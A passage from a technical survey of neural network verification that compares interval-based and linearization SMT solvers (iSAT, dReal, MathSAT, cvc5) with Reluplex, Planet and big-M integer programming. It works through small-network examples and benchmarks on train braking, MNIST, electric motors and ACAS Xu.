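Two end points are enough because the sigmoid is always increasing. Its inverse exists only for y strictly between 0 and 1, so Grundt and colleagues set it to minus infinity for y ≤ 0 and to plus infinity for y ≥ 1. In those cases the bound on y does not restrict x.

Composition gives the same intervals as the dedicated rules, apart from rounding and small improvements that are ignored. The dependency problem does not arise because x occurs only once in the formula. The dedicated propagator is faster, since one call replaces several, and it needs no auxiliary variables. Of the three encodings, only the boxes lose precision.

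On the small network, these rules prove that y never exceeds 1.5, which forward intervals alone cannot do because they stop at 1.76. As in the ReLU version, the solver reasons backward from the output. At the start each neuron is at most σ(2), or about 0.881. For y to exceed 1.5, each neuron must therefore be above 0.619. The inverse turns this into a bound on the weighted sums, which must both be above 0.486. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 must lie between −0.514 and 0.514. The narrower range of x2 gives a smaller upper bound for each neuron, and the next round starts from there:

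| Round | Each neuron is at most | so each must be above | and each weighted sum above | which leaves x2 between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.619 | 0.486 | −0.514 and 0.514 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.680 | 0.755 | −0.245 and 0.245 |
| 3 | 0.776 | 0.724 | 0.963 | −0.037 and 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.738 | 0.762 | 1.162 | no value is left |

In round four, x2 would have to be both above 0.162 and below −0.162, so the solver has proved the query unsatisfiable without splitting any interval.

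For a threshold of 1.47, which leaves a slack of only 0.008, the same calculation takes ten rounds, while the ReLU network with that slack needs about 127. The sigmoid's curve helps reduce the number of rounds. When x2 moves away from zero, one weighted sum rises and the other falls by the same amount. With ReLU, the two effects on y cancel exactly, so y reaches its maximum along a whole edge of the input square. The sigmoid flattens as its input grows, so the neuron whose sum falls loses more than the other one gains. This makes values of x2 far from zero easier to exclude.

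### Train braking

Grundt and colleagues tested the three encodings on a simplified emergency brake from the European Train Control System. One train follows another, which in the worst case is standing still. The following train must brake if stopping 400 metres short of the train ahead would require a deceleration of more than 0.7 metres per second squared. The required deceleration is v²/(2d), where v is the following train's speed and d is the distance left before the 400-metre margin.

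They trained 16 networks to approximate this rule, each on 200,000 generated examples. Each network takes the speed and the two positions as inputs and has two outputs, one for braking and one against. The networks have two to five hidden layers with 12, 25, 50 or 100 neurons each, so the smallest has 24 hidden neurons and the largest has 500.

In each test iSAT looked for an input on which the vote against braking wins. Grundt and colleagues ran it on every network in four situations, with a limit of four hours per run:

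- any inputs at all
- the following train is really behind the other one
- the trains are 20 kilometres apart and the following train is faster than 25 metres per second
- both trains are within the first 800 metres of track and the following train is faster than 25 metres per second

In the third situation the train has plenty of room, so a good network does not brake and iSAT should find a solution quickly. Only the last situation requires a proof. A train at 25 metres per second needs 446 metres to stop at the maximum deceleration, but it enters the margin after at most 400, so the network should always brake.

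| | Dedicated propagator | Composition | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs finished, out of 64 | 36 | 32 | 26 |
| Total time, including runs that hit the limit | 4.87 days | 5.74 days | 7.14 days |
| Average time of a finished run | about 8 minutes | about 18 minutes | about 45 minutes |
| Networks proved to brake in the last situation, out of 16 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The third row follows from the first two, since every unfinished run used its full four hours. The average finished run was short compared with the limit, which suggests a somewhat longer limit would not have changed the results much.

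The boxes did worst in every row. On many runs they were about ten times slower than the dedicated propagator, though on a few they were much faster. The other encodings proved two networks safe, one with two layers of 25 neurons and one with two layers of 50. With boxes, iSAT returned only a candidate solution for one of these networks and ran out of time on the other. Grundt and colleagues suspect that the boxes add too much logic. At 34 rules per neuron, the largest network needs 17,000. They did not test this explanation, but they dropped the boxes from the rest of the study.

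Grundt and colleagues ran the remaining tests on the version of iSAT they had changed to build balanced sums. Its solving time on long sums still grows exponentially with the number of terms, but more slowly than before the change.

The next task, which was meant to be harder, allowed any speed from 20 to 80 metres per second and any distance between the trains from 0 to 400 metres. Within these ranges the following train is already inside the safety margin, so the network must always brake. A person would find this the easiest case, but none of the training examples had the train inside the margin. Ordinary testing with examples from the same generator would also have missed this region, which a proof covers.

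With the dedicated propagator, iSAT finished 8 of the 16 networks within four hours and proved 6 of them safe. With composition it finished 4 and proved 2. The runs that finished without a proof ended with a solution or a candidate solution. The two networks that both encodings proved have 12 neurons per layer, in two and in five layers. The dedicated propagator added these four:

- two layers of 50 neurons
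- two layers of 100
- three layers of 12
- four layers of 50

The largest of these networks have 200 hidden neurons, far more than the three in NeVer's robot arm. But a network's size is a poor predictor of whether iSAT can verify it. iSAT verified the network with four layers of 50 neurons but not the ones with four layers of 12 or two layers of 25. Grundt and colleagues conclude that solving time depends strongly on the network's structure and the property being checked, as well as on size. Users therefore have to run iSAT on a new network of this size to find out whether it will finish.

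### Handwritten digits

The last test used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Grundt and colleagues trained two networks on it, each with 784 inputs and two hidden layers. The layers have 392 and 196 neurons in one network, and 784 and 392 in the other. They drew 20 images, allowed every pixel to change by 1% of the full range from black to white, and tested whether a wrong digit could then score at least as high as the right one.

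Grundt and colleagues wrote a separate constraint system for each of an image's nine wrong digits, instead of one query covering all nine, to make the problem easier for iSAT to solve. That gives 9 systems per image, 180 per network and 360 in total.

With the dedicated propagator, iSAT proved 119 of the 360 instances unsatisfiable, and with composition 118. All the others reached the four-hour limit, so iSAT found no counterexamples. The experiments used only two networks, although Grundt and colleagues describe the 119 as "networks" proved safe. Each proof rules out one wrong label for one image on one network. If iSAT proves that a 7 cannot become a 1, it might still become a 9, so the image is robust only if all nine proofs succeed. The 119 proofs could therefore establish robustness for at most 13 of the 40 combinations of an image and a network, and for none if they are spread evenly.

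iSAT proved some properties of a network with 1,176 hidden neurons, although it had failed on braking networks with fewer than 50, probably because the input region was much smaller. Each pixel could move by only 1% in either direction, so the intervals start out very narrow, and a wrong digit that scores far below the right one is easy to rule out. The braking task, by contrast, covered most of the possible speeds. The successful proofs were also spread almost evenly over the two digit networks, although one is twice as large as the other.

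The dedicated propagator made almost no difference on the digits, where the two encodings took the same time on nearly every system, apart from outliers. Judging by the number of operations, this is probably because most of iSAT's work there is computing sums. The larger digit network has about 926,000 weights, nearly 800 per sigmoid. The braking network with two layers of 12 neurons has fewer than 10 weights per sigmoid, so a faster sigmoid saves a noticeable share of the work. Grundt and colleagues recommend writing a dedicated propagator only for activation functions that occur often enough in the networks to justify the effort.

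### Other activation functions

They recommend composition for everything else and consider it iSAT's main strength. A user can write an unusual activation function as a formula without changing the solver. iSAT is less suited to the linear part of a network, which is usually by far the larger part.

Composition is less precise for some activation functions than for the sigmoid. Swish, for example, is x·sigmoid(x), so x occurs twice. For x between −1 and 1, its true range is −0.269 to 0.731, but interval arithmetic returns −0.731 to 0.731 because of the dependency problem. The solver can recover the lost precision by splitting x, but that takes time at every neuron. A dedicated propagator for such a function would compute tighter bounds and do so faster.

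Moradkhani and Fränzle (2021) argue for iSAT on the same grounds in *Functional verification of cyber-physical systems containing machine-learnt components*. They note that most SMT solvers and specialised verifiers support only piecewise linear activation functions, while iSAT also accepts curved ones. Moradkhani pursued this idea in her doctoral thesis, which still lists the size and nonlinearity of networks among the main obstacles for SMT solvers.

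Grundt and colleagues did not test any other verifier. Their tests show which encoding suits iSAT best, but a solver that uses linear bounds might have settled the same 360 digit queries in minutes, or failed on them too. They call a comparison of speed and precision with other tools indispensable, but left it to future work.

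## dReal and other solvers for nonlinear functions

iSAT returns a candidate solution without a bound on how much the points in the box might violate the constraints. dReal (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2013), an open-source solver that also reasons with intervals, limits this error to a value the user chooses. It accepts polynomials, exponentials and trigonometric functions, among others. MathSAT and cvc5, two general SMT solvers, handle the exponential differently. They start with almost no constraints on the curve and add linear ones wherever a proposed solution is wrong.

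### Satisfiable up to δ

The theory behind dReal comes from Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*. The user picks a small positive number δ, such as 0.001, and the solver gives one of two answers:

- "unsatisfiable", which means that the formula has no solution
- "δ-satisfiable", which means that the formula has a solution if every constraint may be off by up to δ

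To define "off by δ", Gao and colleagues first write every constraint as an equation f(x) = 0. For example, y > 2 becomes y − 2 − v = 0, where v is a new variable that must be positive. They then replace each equation with |f(x)| ≤ δ. For y > 2, the result is equivalent to y > 2 − δ.

If a formula has no solution but its loosened version does, both answers are correct and the solver may return either. The solver therefore never has to distinguish a value of exactly 2 from one slightly above 2, which limited precision might not allow. A solver that always finishes with a correct answer of this kind is called δ-complete. Gao and colleagues prove that such solvers exist for any functions that a computer can approximate to any desired precision, provided every variable has a bounded range.

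The proof uses a grid fine enough that no f changes by more than δ/4 between any point of the box and the nearest grid point. Every f is computed at every grid point with an error of at most δ/8. If all the computed values at some grid point are within δ/2 of zero, the true values are within 5δ/8, so the formula is δ-satisfiable. Otherwise, at every grid point some f is at least 3δ/8 away from zero. That f can come at most δ/4 closer to zero at the points nearest to that grid point, so it can't reach zero there, and the formula has no solution.

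This is impractical because, even with only two inputs, the grid for the output of the small network would have about 64 million points at δ = 0.001. Instead, dReal shrinks and splits boxes as iSAT does, and reports "δ-satisfiable" when every side of a remaining box is below a set width. Gao and colleagues show that this loop is δ-complete if the final boxes are small enough and the shrinking step never enlarges a box, discards a solution, or keeps a box on which interval arithmetic already excludes f = 0.

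Unlike iSAT, dReal keeps the SAT solver separate from the interval reasoning. This makes little difference for a query with a single condition on the output.

### "Can y exceed 2?" once more

On the small ReLU network, y never exceeds 2, so the query "can y exceed 2?" is unsatisfiable. With δ = 0.001, the loosened query requires only y > 1.999. The input x = (1, 0) satisfies this because both neurons output 1 and y is exactly 2, so dReal may answer "δ-satisfiable" with a tiny box around (1, 0). "Unsatisfiable" would also be correct, but interval propagation cannot prove it. A smaller δ does not help, because 2 is greater than 2 − δ for every positive δ.

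iSAT fails on this query in much the same way, with a candidate solution along the edge x1 = 1. But iSAT's settings limit the width of the box, so the user has to work out what that width means for y. With dReal the user limits the error, and the box has to be small enough to match. Here y varies by at most twice the width of the box, so a width of 0.0005 is enough for δ = 0.001.

If the slack is larger than δ, a δ-complete solver has to answer "unsatisfiable". For a threshold of 2.01, for example, the loosened query is whether y can exceed 2.009, which it cannot. A "δ-satisfiable" answer therefore means that the property is either false or true by only a small margin. Gao and colleagues consider this useful to know, since a system that a tiny perturbation makes unsafe "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice".

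The size of the margin depends on how the user writes the query. If y is one long formula in x1 and x2, dReal loosens only the threshold. If every intermediate result has its own equation, each equation may be off by δ. The small network has five such equations, so y can reach 2 + 5δ, and the solver may report any threshold below 2 + 6δ as δ-satisfiable. In a deeper network, the weights multiply these errors. An error of δ in the first layer that passes through three weights of 10 grows to 1,000δ, although the real network makes no such error. The user can rerun dReal with a smaller δ, but *Generate and Verify* (2020) notes that this may never produce a definite answer.

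### Adding lines where the solution is wrong

Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2018), in *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization*, describe the method that MathSAT uses. cvc5 implements it too. For a formula that contains exp(x), it works as follows:

1. Replace exp(x) by an unknown value E, and state a few simple facts about it. For instance, E is positive, and E is greater than x + 1 unless x is 0.
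2. Solve the resulting linear problem. If it has no solution, neither does the original formula, because the real exponential satisfies all the stated facts.
3. If it has a solution, compute upper and lower bounds on the true exponential at the proposed x. If the proposed E lies outside them, add a line that rules it out and return to step 2.

Suppose the solver proposes x = 1 and E = 2.2. This fits the stated facts, but exp(1) is about 2.718, so the proposed point lies below the curve. The exponential curves upward, so all of its tangents lie below it. The tangent at x = 1, with its slope rounded down to be safe, gives

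E ≥ 2.71·x.

This holds for every x and excludes the value 2.2. If the solver had tried E = 4, the point would lie above the curve, and a tangent could not exclude it. The solver would then add secants, straight lines between two points on the curve. The one from 0 to 1 gives E ≤ 1 + 1.719·x for x between 0 and 1, and another covers the interval to the right of 1.

Lines have an advantage over intervals because a linear solver can add them up. Take the small network with sigmoid neurons and the query "can y exceed 1.5?". Imagine a solver that treats the sigmoid itself as the unknown function and proposes x = (1, 0) with h1 = h2 = 0.8. Both weighted sums are 1, and sigmoid(1) is only 0.731. The sigmoid bends downward there, so this time the tangent is an upper bound. Rounded up slightly, it is

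h ≤ 0.5345 + 0.1967·s,

which holds for every weighted sum s between −2 and 2. Adding the bounds for the two neurons gives

y ≤ 1.069 + 0.1967·(s1 + s2) = 1.069 + 0.3934·x1 ≤ 1.4624.

The x2 terms cancel, and one line per neuron is enough to answer the query. The same lines also prove that y never exceeds 1.47, just above its true maximum of about 1.4621. Interval propagation needed ten rounds to prove that bound.

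This example makes the method look a little better than it is, because the proposed point happened to be the true maximum. From another starting point, the solver would have needed more lines. MathSAT and cvc5 also have no built-in sigmoid, so the user has to write 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The solver must then approximate both the exponential and the product h·(1 + exp(−s)), since it treats multiplication of two variables as another unknown function.

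Unlike dReal, MathSAT can answer "satisfiable" without a tolerance. It cannot write down the exact value of exp(1), which is irrational, so it computes bounds and tries to show that the formula holds for every value between them. At x = (1, 0), for example, each sigmoid neuron outputs a value between 0.731 and 0.7311. Any values in this range put y above 1.4, so the query "can y exceed 1.4?" is satisfiable.

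### Results on general formulas

Cimatti and colleagues tested MathSAT, dReal and iSAT3 on 2,512 formulas, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. MathSAT solved 906, which was 127 more than dReal. iSAT3 could not take part at first because it needs a bounded range for every variable. They therefore ran two of the three groups again with every variable between −300 and 300. One group describes runs of hybrid systems, for which iSAT's developers built it, and the other consists of mathematical inequalities:

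| | Hybrid systems (887 formulas) | Mathematics (681 formulas) |
|---|---|---|
| MathSAT | 84 satisfiable, 556 unsatisfiable | 215 unsatisfiable |
| iSAT3 | 35 satisfiable, 470 unsatisfiable, 87 candidate solutions | 212 unsatisfiable, 137 candidate solutions |
| dReal | 403 unsatisfiable, 251 δ-satisfiable | 302 unsatisfiable, 245 δ-satisfiable |

All of the mathematical formulas are unsatisfiable, so none of the 245 "δ-satisfiable" answers in that column corresponds to an actual solution. In many cases dReal also printed a message that it had reached the limit of its numerical precision. Cimatti and colleagues doubt that the δ guarantee holds for those answers.

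Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti (2026), in *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics*, ran newer versions on the same 2,512 formulas and found the same weakness. With δ = 0.001, dReal returned "unsatisfiable" 643 times and "δ-satisfiable" 558 times, and lowering δ to one billionth hardly changed its performance. Their own solver, Yices-TRA, proved that at least 226 of the 558 δ-satisfiable formulas (40%) have no solution, so "δ-satisfiable" does not mean "probably satisfiable".

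Yices-TRA works like MathSAT but adds polynomials instead of straight lines. It proved 954 formulas unsatisfiable, more than any other solver in the test. Most of its lead over MathSAT came in the first seconds, and by the time limit MathSAT was only 44 formulas behind. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues suspect that lines need more rounds than polynomials but may scale better. That could matter for neural networks, which have many simple constraints. The test does not show whether it does, because its formulas do not come from neural networks.

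### The electric-motor networks

The most detailed test of MathSAT and cvc5 on neural networks is still from 2023. In *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina set out to measure how much off-the-shelf solvers had improved since Pulina and Tacchella's 2012 comparison. They trained networks on 185 hours of sensor data from an electric motor to predict its torque and two internal temperatures from nine measurements, such as voltages and the coolant temperature.

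The experiments used five architectures: one hidden layer of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and two hidden layers of 16 and 8 or of 32 and 16. Each was trained separately with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, giving 15 networks. For each network, the solvers had to determine whether changing every input by at most 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 could change some output by at least 0.1 or at least 1. This made 90 queries, each with a one-hour limit. Two other SMT solvers, Z3 and Yices2, were run only on the ReLU queries because they did not support the exponential function used in sigmoid and tanh.

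| Queries solved | ReLU (30) | Sigmoid (30) | Tanh (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathSAT | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| cvc5 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Z3 | 26 | not supported | not supported |
| Yices2 | 26 | not supported | not supported |

On ReLU networks the solvers need only linear arithmetic, and most queries took seconds. The hardest query that any solver solved was on the network with 64 neurons, and it took MathSAT and cvc5 about 48 minutes each.

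The seven successes with the sigmoid prove only that no output changes by 1 or more. Guidotti and colleagues scaled their data to between 0 and 1, or −1 and 1, depending on the activation function. The range for the sigmoid was presumably 0 to 1, so a change of 1 is as large as the entire range of the training data. No solver proved the tighter property for any network. On the ReLU networks, all four solvers found counterexamples to it every time, even when the inputs could move by only 0.001. An output that moves 100 times as far as any input would be surprising in a network of 16 neurons, so it would be worth running the networks on these counterexamples.

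In one of its failures, MathSAT ran out of time on the sigmoid network with 64 neurons when the inputs could change by 0.001 and the output had to change by 1. Propagating intervals forward through the network might have settled this in one pass. If no weight is larger than 1 in magnitude, each weighted sum changes by at most 9 × 0.001 = 0.009. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so each neuron changes by at most 0.00225 and the output by at most 64 × 0.00225 = 0.144. The trained weights may well be larger, but they would have to be much larger for the output to change by 1. A solver that starts by treating the sigmoid as an unknown function does not have these bounds and has to discover them one line at a time.

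The encoding may also have contributed to the failures on tanh. Guidotti and colleagues wrote the function with both e^x and e^(−x), which gives the solver two exponentials per neuron. The equivalent formula 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1 needs only one.

They concluded that even solvers that support the exponential function struggle to verify such networks reliably, and that MathSAT and cvc5 are the most suitable of the four. They based their recommendation of cvc5 only on the ReLU networks. The same three researchers also tried nonlinear solvers on computer-vision networks in *Verifying Neural Networks with Non-Linear SMT Solvers* (2023).

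Both solvers have since had new releases, but better results on general formulas do not show how well they would handle the motor networks. One improvement makes cvc5's results easier to trust. According to the release notes for version 1.3.0, a separate program can check the solver's proofs, and the developers expect these proofs to be complete for every feature in its "safe mode".

### dlinear

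Another recent project, dlinear, keeps dReal's tolerance but handles only linear constraints, so it accepts ReLU but not the sigmoid. Its *Delta-complete SMT solver for linear programming* page describes it as a fork of dReal4 and an earlier dlinear4. The solver treats each ReLU as an if-then-else and uses bounds to decide the condition where it can. In an example from a slide presentation on dlinear, a neuron computes 2·x1 + 3·x2 − 1, with x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [4, 7]. The sum is at least 11, so the ReLU passes it on unchanged and the solver can drop the other case.

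The slides also include a table comparing dlinear with four specialised verifiers. According to the table, dlinear, unlike α,β-CROWN, accepts unbounded inputs and constraints that link several inputs. But it is the only one of the five marked as not efficient, and the slides list benchmarks as future work. For now, dlinear is a candidate for small ReLU queries with unusual conditions, and there is no published evidence on how large a network it can handle.

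### When a general solver is worth it

dReal can accept almost any function because it needs only one thing from it, a way to compute bounds over an interval. *Generate and Verify* lists convolutions, softmax and batch normalisation alongside the usual activation functions. The same paper uses dReal to reason about two networks at once, a decoder that generates images and the network that interprets them. It also names scalability as the main obstacle to wider use.

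General solvers can handle many kinds of problems but scale poorly on networks for the same reason. They treat a network as a long list of constraints, not as a sequence of layers through which bounds could pass in order. Each sigmoid neuron adds a curve that the solver must split into boxes or cover with lines. In the motor study, MathSAT needed 2.4 seconds for a proof on the sigmoid network with 16 neurons. The same proof with 32 neurons took almost 25 minutes, about 600 times as long.

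A general solver is therefore most useful when the formula is short but contains an unusual function. *LinSyn* (2022) uses dReal in this way, to check straight-line bounds for arbitrary activation functions. The sigmoid line from the small network can serve as an example. To check it, dReal would look for an s between −2 and 2 with

sigmoid(s) > 0.5345 + 0.1967·s.

This query has one variable, however large the network is. If dReal returns "unsatisfiable", the bound is safe to use at every neuron whose input stays in that range, and a faster program can do the rest of the verification. *LinSyn* has to shift each line outward by δ, because dReal cannot confirm a line that touches the curve. With δ = 10^(−7), the shift loses almost no precision and the running time is still acceptable.

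Small controllers are another good case, because the network and the physics can go into the same formula. To prove that a controller brings a system to rest at a target state, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves. The solver searches for a state at which the function fails to decrease. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, extended the δ-complete approach to questions of the form "is there a setting that works for every state?", so that a solver can help design a controller as well as check it.

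Neural network verifiers are now an alternative to general solvers for these problems. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to give α,β-CROWN a Lyapunov query that includes the controller and the equations of motion, all written as ordinary PyTorch code.

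## Reluplex, Marabou and integer programming

In the electric-motor tests, MathSAT solved far more queries on ReLU networks than on sigmoid networks of the same sizes. A ReLU neuron is either active, with a positive weighted sum s and output h = s, or inactive, with output h = 0. A solver that checks every combination of these states, using one linear program for each, always finishes and needs no tolerance.

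The number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs overwhelms general SMT solvers. Two specialised solvers published in 2017, Reluplex and Planet, avoid checking most of them. Reluplex proved properties of networks with 300 hidden neurons, whereas earlier tools had handled at most about 20.

### A triangle around each ReLU

Suppose a solver knows that a neuron's weighted sum s lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Such a neuron is unstable, since it could be active or inactive. Ehlers, who developed Planet, replaces its ReLU with three linear inequalities:

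h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l).

The first two keep h from falling below the ReLU. The third keeps h on or below the straight line between the ReLU's values at l and at u. Together they form a triangle containing every correct pair of s and h and some incorrect ones. No set of linear inequalities can be tighter for a single neuron with these bounds. As with NeVer's boxes, a proof for the relaxed network also holds for the real one.

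In the small ReLU network, both weighted sums lie between −2 and 2, so the third inequality is h ≤ s/2 + 1. Adding it up for the two neurons gives

y ≤ (s1 + s2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

This is better than the interval bound of 4 because the x2 terms cancel, but the true maximum is 2. For example, the relaxation allows y = 3 at x = (1, 0), with h1 = h2 = 1.5. Both weighted sums are 1 at this input, so the real neurons each output 1, and the proposed solution violates both ReLUs.

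To remove it, the solver splits on the first neuron:

- If the neuron is inactive, s1 is at most 0 and h1 is 0. Then y = h2, which is at most 2.
- If it is active, h1 = s1. At x = (1, 0) this means h1 = 1, so y can be at most 2.5 there.

Neither case still allows the solution with y = 3 at (1, 0). But the active case allows y = 3 at x = (1, 1), with h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, although the second neuron actually outputs 0 there. So the solver splits this case again. If the second neuron is also active, y = 2·x1, and if it is inactive, y = s1. Either way, y is at most 2.

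Three cases are therefore enough to prove that y never exceeds 2, compared with four if we tried every combination. Interval propagation in iSAT and dReal could not prove this bound. The saving grows quickly with the size of the network, because closing a case early also closes every case below it. This repeated bounding and splitting is called branch and bound.

### How Reluplex repairs a wrong solution

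*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is designed to avoid splitting for as long as possible. It starts from the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a value for every variable, and these values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds. The algorithm moves such a variable back within its bounds and adjusts others to keep the equations true. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can move in a direction that would help, the constraints have no solution.

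As it runs, the algorithm repeatedly rewrites its equations in terms of different variables. For instance, it can combine s1 = x1 + x2 and s2 = x1 − x2 into s1 = 2·x1 − s2, which no longer contains x2. iSAT never combines equations in this way.

Reluplex stores s and h as two separate variables for each neuron and lets them disagree for a time. It works as follows:

1. Set every variable to 0.
2. Move variables that are out of bounds back inside, as in the simplex method.
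3. When all bounds hold, look for a neuron with h ≠ max(0, s). Repair it by changing h to fit s or s to fit h. If this pushes another variable out of bounds, return to step 2.
4. If the same neuron has already needed five repairs, split on it and treat the active and inactive cases separately.

The query is satisfiable if the solver finds values that satisfy every bound and every ReLU, and unsatisfiable if every case fails. Katz and colleagues chose the limit of five because it worked well in their tests.

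Here is one possible run on the small network, for the query "can y be at least 1.5?":

| | x1 | x2 | s1 | h1 | s2 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise y to 1.5 by raising h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Repair the first ReLU by raising s1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Bring x1 back to 1 and raise x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
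| Repair the second ReLU by raising h2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Every bound and both ReLUs now hold, so x = (1, 0.5) is a genuine solution, and the solver found it without splitting.

No sequence of repairs can succeed on an unsatisfiable query, so Reluplex depends more on its bounds. It derives new bounds on the variables from each rewritten equation, much as iSAT does. A neuron must be active if the lower bound of s becomes positive, and inactive if the upper bound becomes negative. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. Like iSAT, Reluplex traces each contradiction back to its cause and can undo several splits at once.

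The method is sound and complete, but Katz and colleagues implemented it with floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have made the program at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 rewriting steps and recomputed the equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee the program's soundness.

### The ACAS Xu tests

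ACAS Xu, which is meant for unmanned aircraft, originally stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, its developers trained 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one of five previous advisories and one of nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two speeds. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

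Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight easy, satisfiable queries, with a four-hour limit on each. Reluplex solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs, solved three. Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none.

They then checked ten properties that matter for the system. The times are totals over all networks on which Reluplex reached an answer:

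| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
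| 5. Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |
| 9. Near intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
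| 10. Far-away intruder, on a different network from property 6: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

In total, there were 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts, which took about ten days of computing. The longest chains of nested splits averaged 47 for property 1 and did not exceed 69 for any property, far below the 300 neurons. Even so, the proofs of property 1 took about 1.5 million splits.

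The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, so the property as stated was stricter than necessary. The violation of property 8 was a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Simulations had already shown it, and the plan was to retrain the network.

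Katz and colleagues also tested robustness around five inputs on one network. For one of these inputs, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 never alter the advice, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. A larger region leaves more neurons unstable, so the solver has to make more splits.

These times come from a 2017 prototype, so they are a poor guide to how long current tools take. The networks are still used as a test case. For example, *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) uses them to test a method for verifying compressed networks.

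### Planet

Until Reluplex splits on a neuron, its linear constraints include nothing like the triangle's upper line, so h can be far too large for s. Planet starts with the triangle for every neuron. A SAT solver then sets one neuron at a time to active or inactive. After each choice, Planet propagates bounds through the network to find other neurons with only one option left. It then runs a linear programming solver on the relaxed network with the choices made so far. If there is no solution, Planet rules out every combination that contains these choices.

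Usually only a few of the choices cause the contradiction. To find them, Planet allows each choice to be violated and uses the linear solver to minimize the total violation. It then strictly enforces the choice with the largest violation and repeats this until no solution remains. The choices it has enforced by then are contradictory on their own, and Planet turns them into a clause for the SAT solver. This clause is much shorter than the full list of choices, so it rules out more combinations. Li and Li save the contradictory sets from one network and check whether they are still contradictory in a compressed version of it, so that the second verification does not have to start from scratch.

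Planet also tightens its triangles before the search. It adds the query to the relaxed network and uses linear programming to compute the smallest and largest possible values of every neuron. Tighter bounds l and u give narrower triangles, which may tighten the bounds further.

Take the query "can y exceed 2.5?" on the small network. The relaxation says that y ≤ x1 + 2, so x1 must be above 0.5. Since x2 lies between −1 and 1, both weighted sums must be above −0.5, whereas at the start they could be as low as −2. With l = −0.5 and u = 2, the upper line of each triangle becomes h ≤ 0.8·s + 0.4, which gives

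y ≤ 0.8·(s1 + s2) + 0.8 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This contradicts y > 2.5, so the solver needs no splits. iSAT's interval propagation also took two rounds for this query, but it needs many more when there is less slack. For a threshold of 2.001, it needs about 1,000 rounds, while triangles need 11 because each round with them roughly halves the distance from l to zero. For a threshold of exactly 2, the solver has to split, however many rounds it runs. Planet would not try all 11 rounds, since it stops tightening when a round changes the bounds by less than 1 in total.

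Planet supports max pooling, a layer common in image networks that outputs the largest of several values. Reluplex could handle it only by rewriting it with many extra ReLUs. Ehlers tested Planet on a network with max pooling and 21 ReLU neurons that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. He ran 500 robustness queries with a limit of one hour each. Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical until he added Planet's linear constraints to their input. Gurobi was then slightly faster than Planet on most queries.

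He also used Planet to verify a network that classifies handwritten digits. In under two minutes, Planet proved that no change of up to 8% to the inner pixels of one image of a 3 makes the network classify it as a 4. For changes of up to 12%, it found no answer in four hours.

### The same problem as an integer program

Gurobi solves mixed integer linear programs, which consist of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. To write a ReLU in this form, give each neuron a variable b that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, and choose a large constant M:

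- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ s
- h ≤ M·b
- h ≤ s + M·(1 − b)

If b is 1, the last line becomes h ≤ s, so h equals s. If b is 0, the third line becomes h ≤ 0, so h is 0 and s cannot be positive. In each case, M is large enough that the other line has no effect. This is the big-M encoding. Katz and colleagues used a version of it with two binary variables per neuron when they ran Gurobi.

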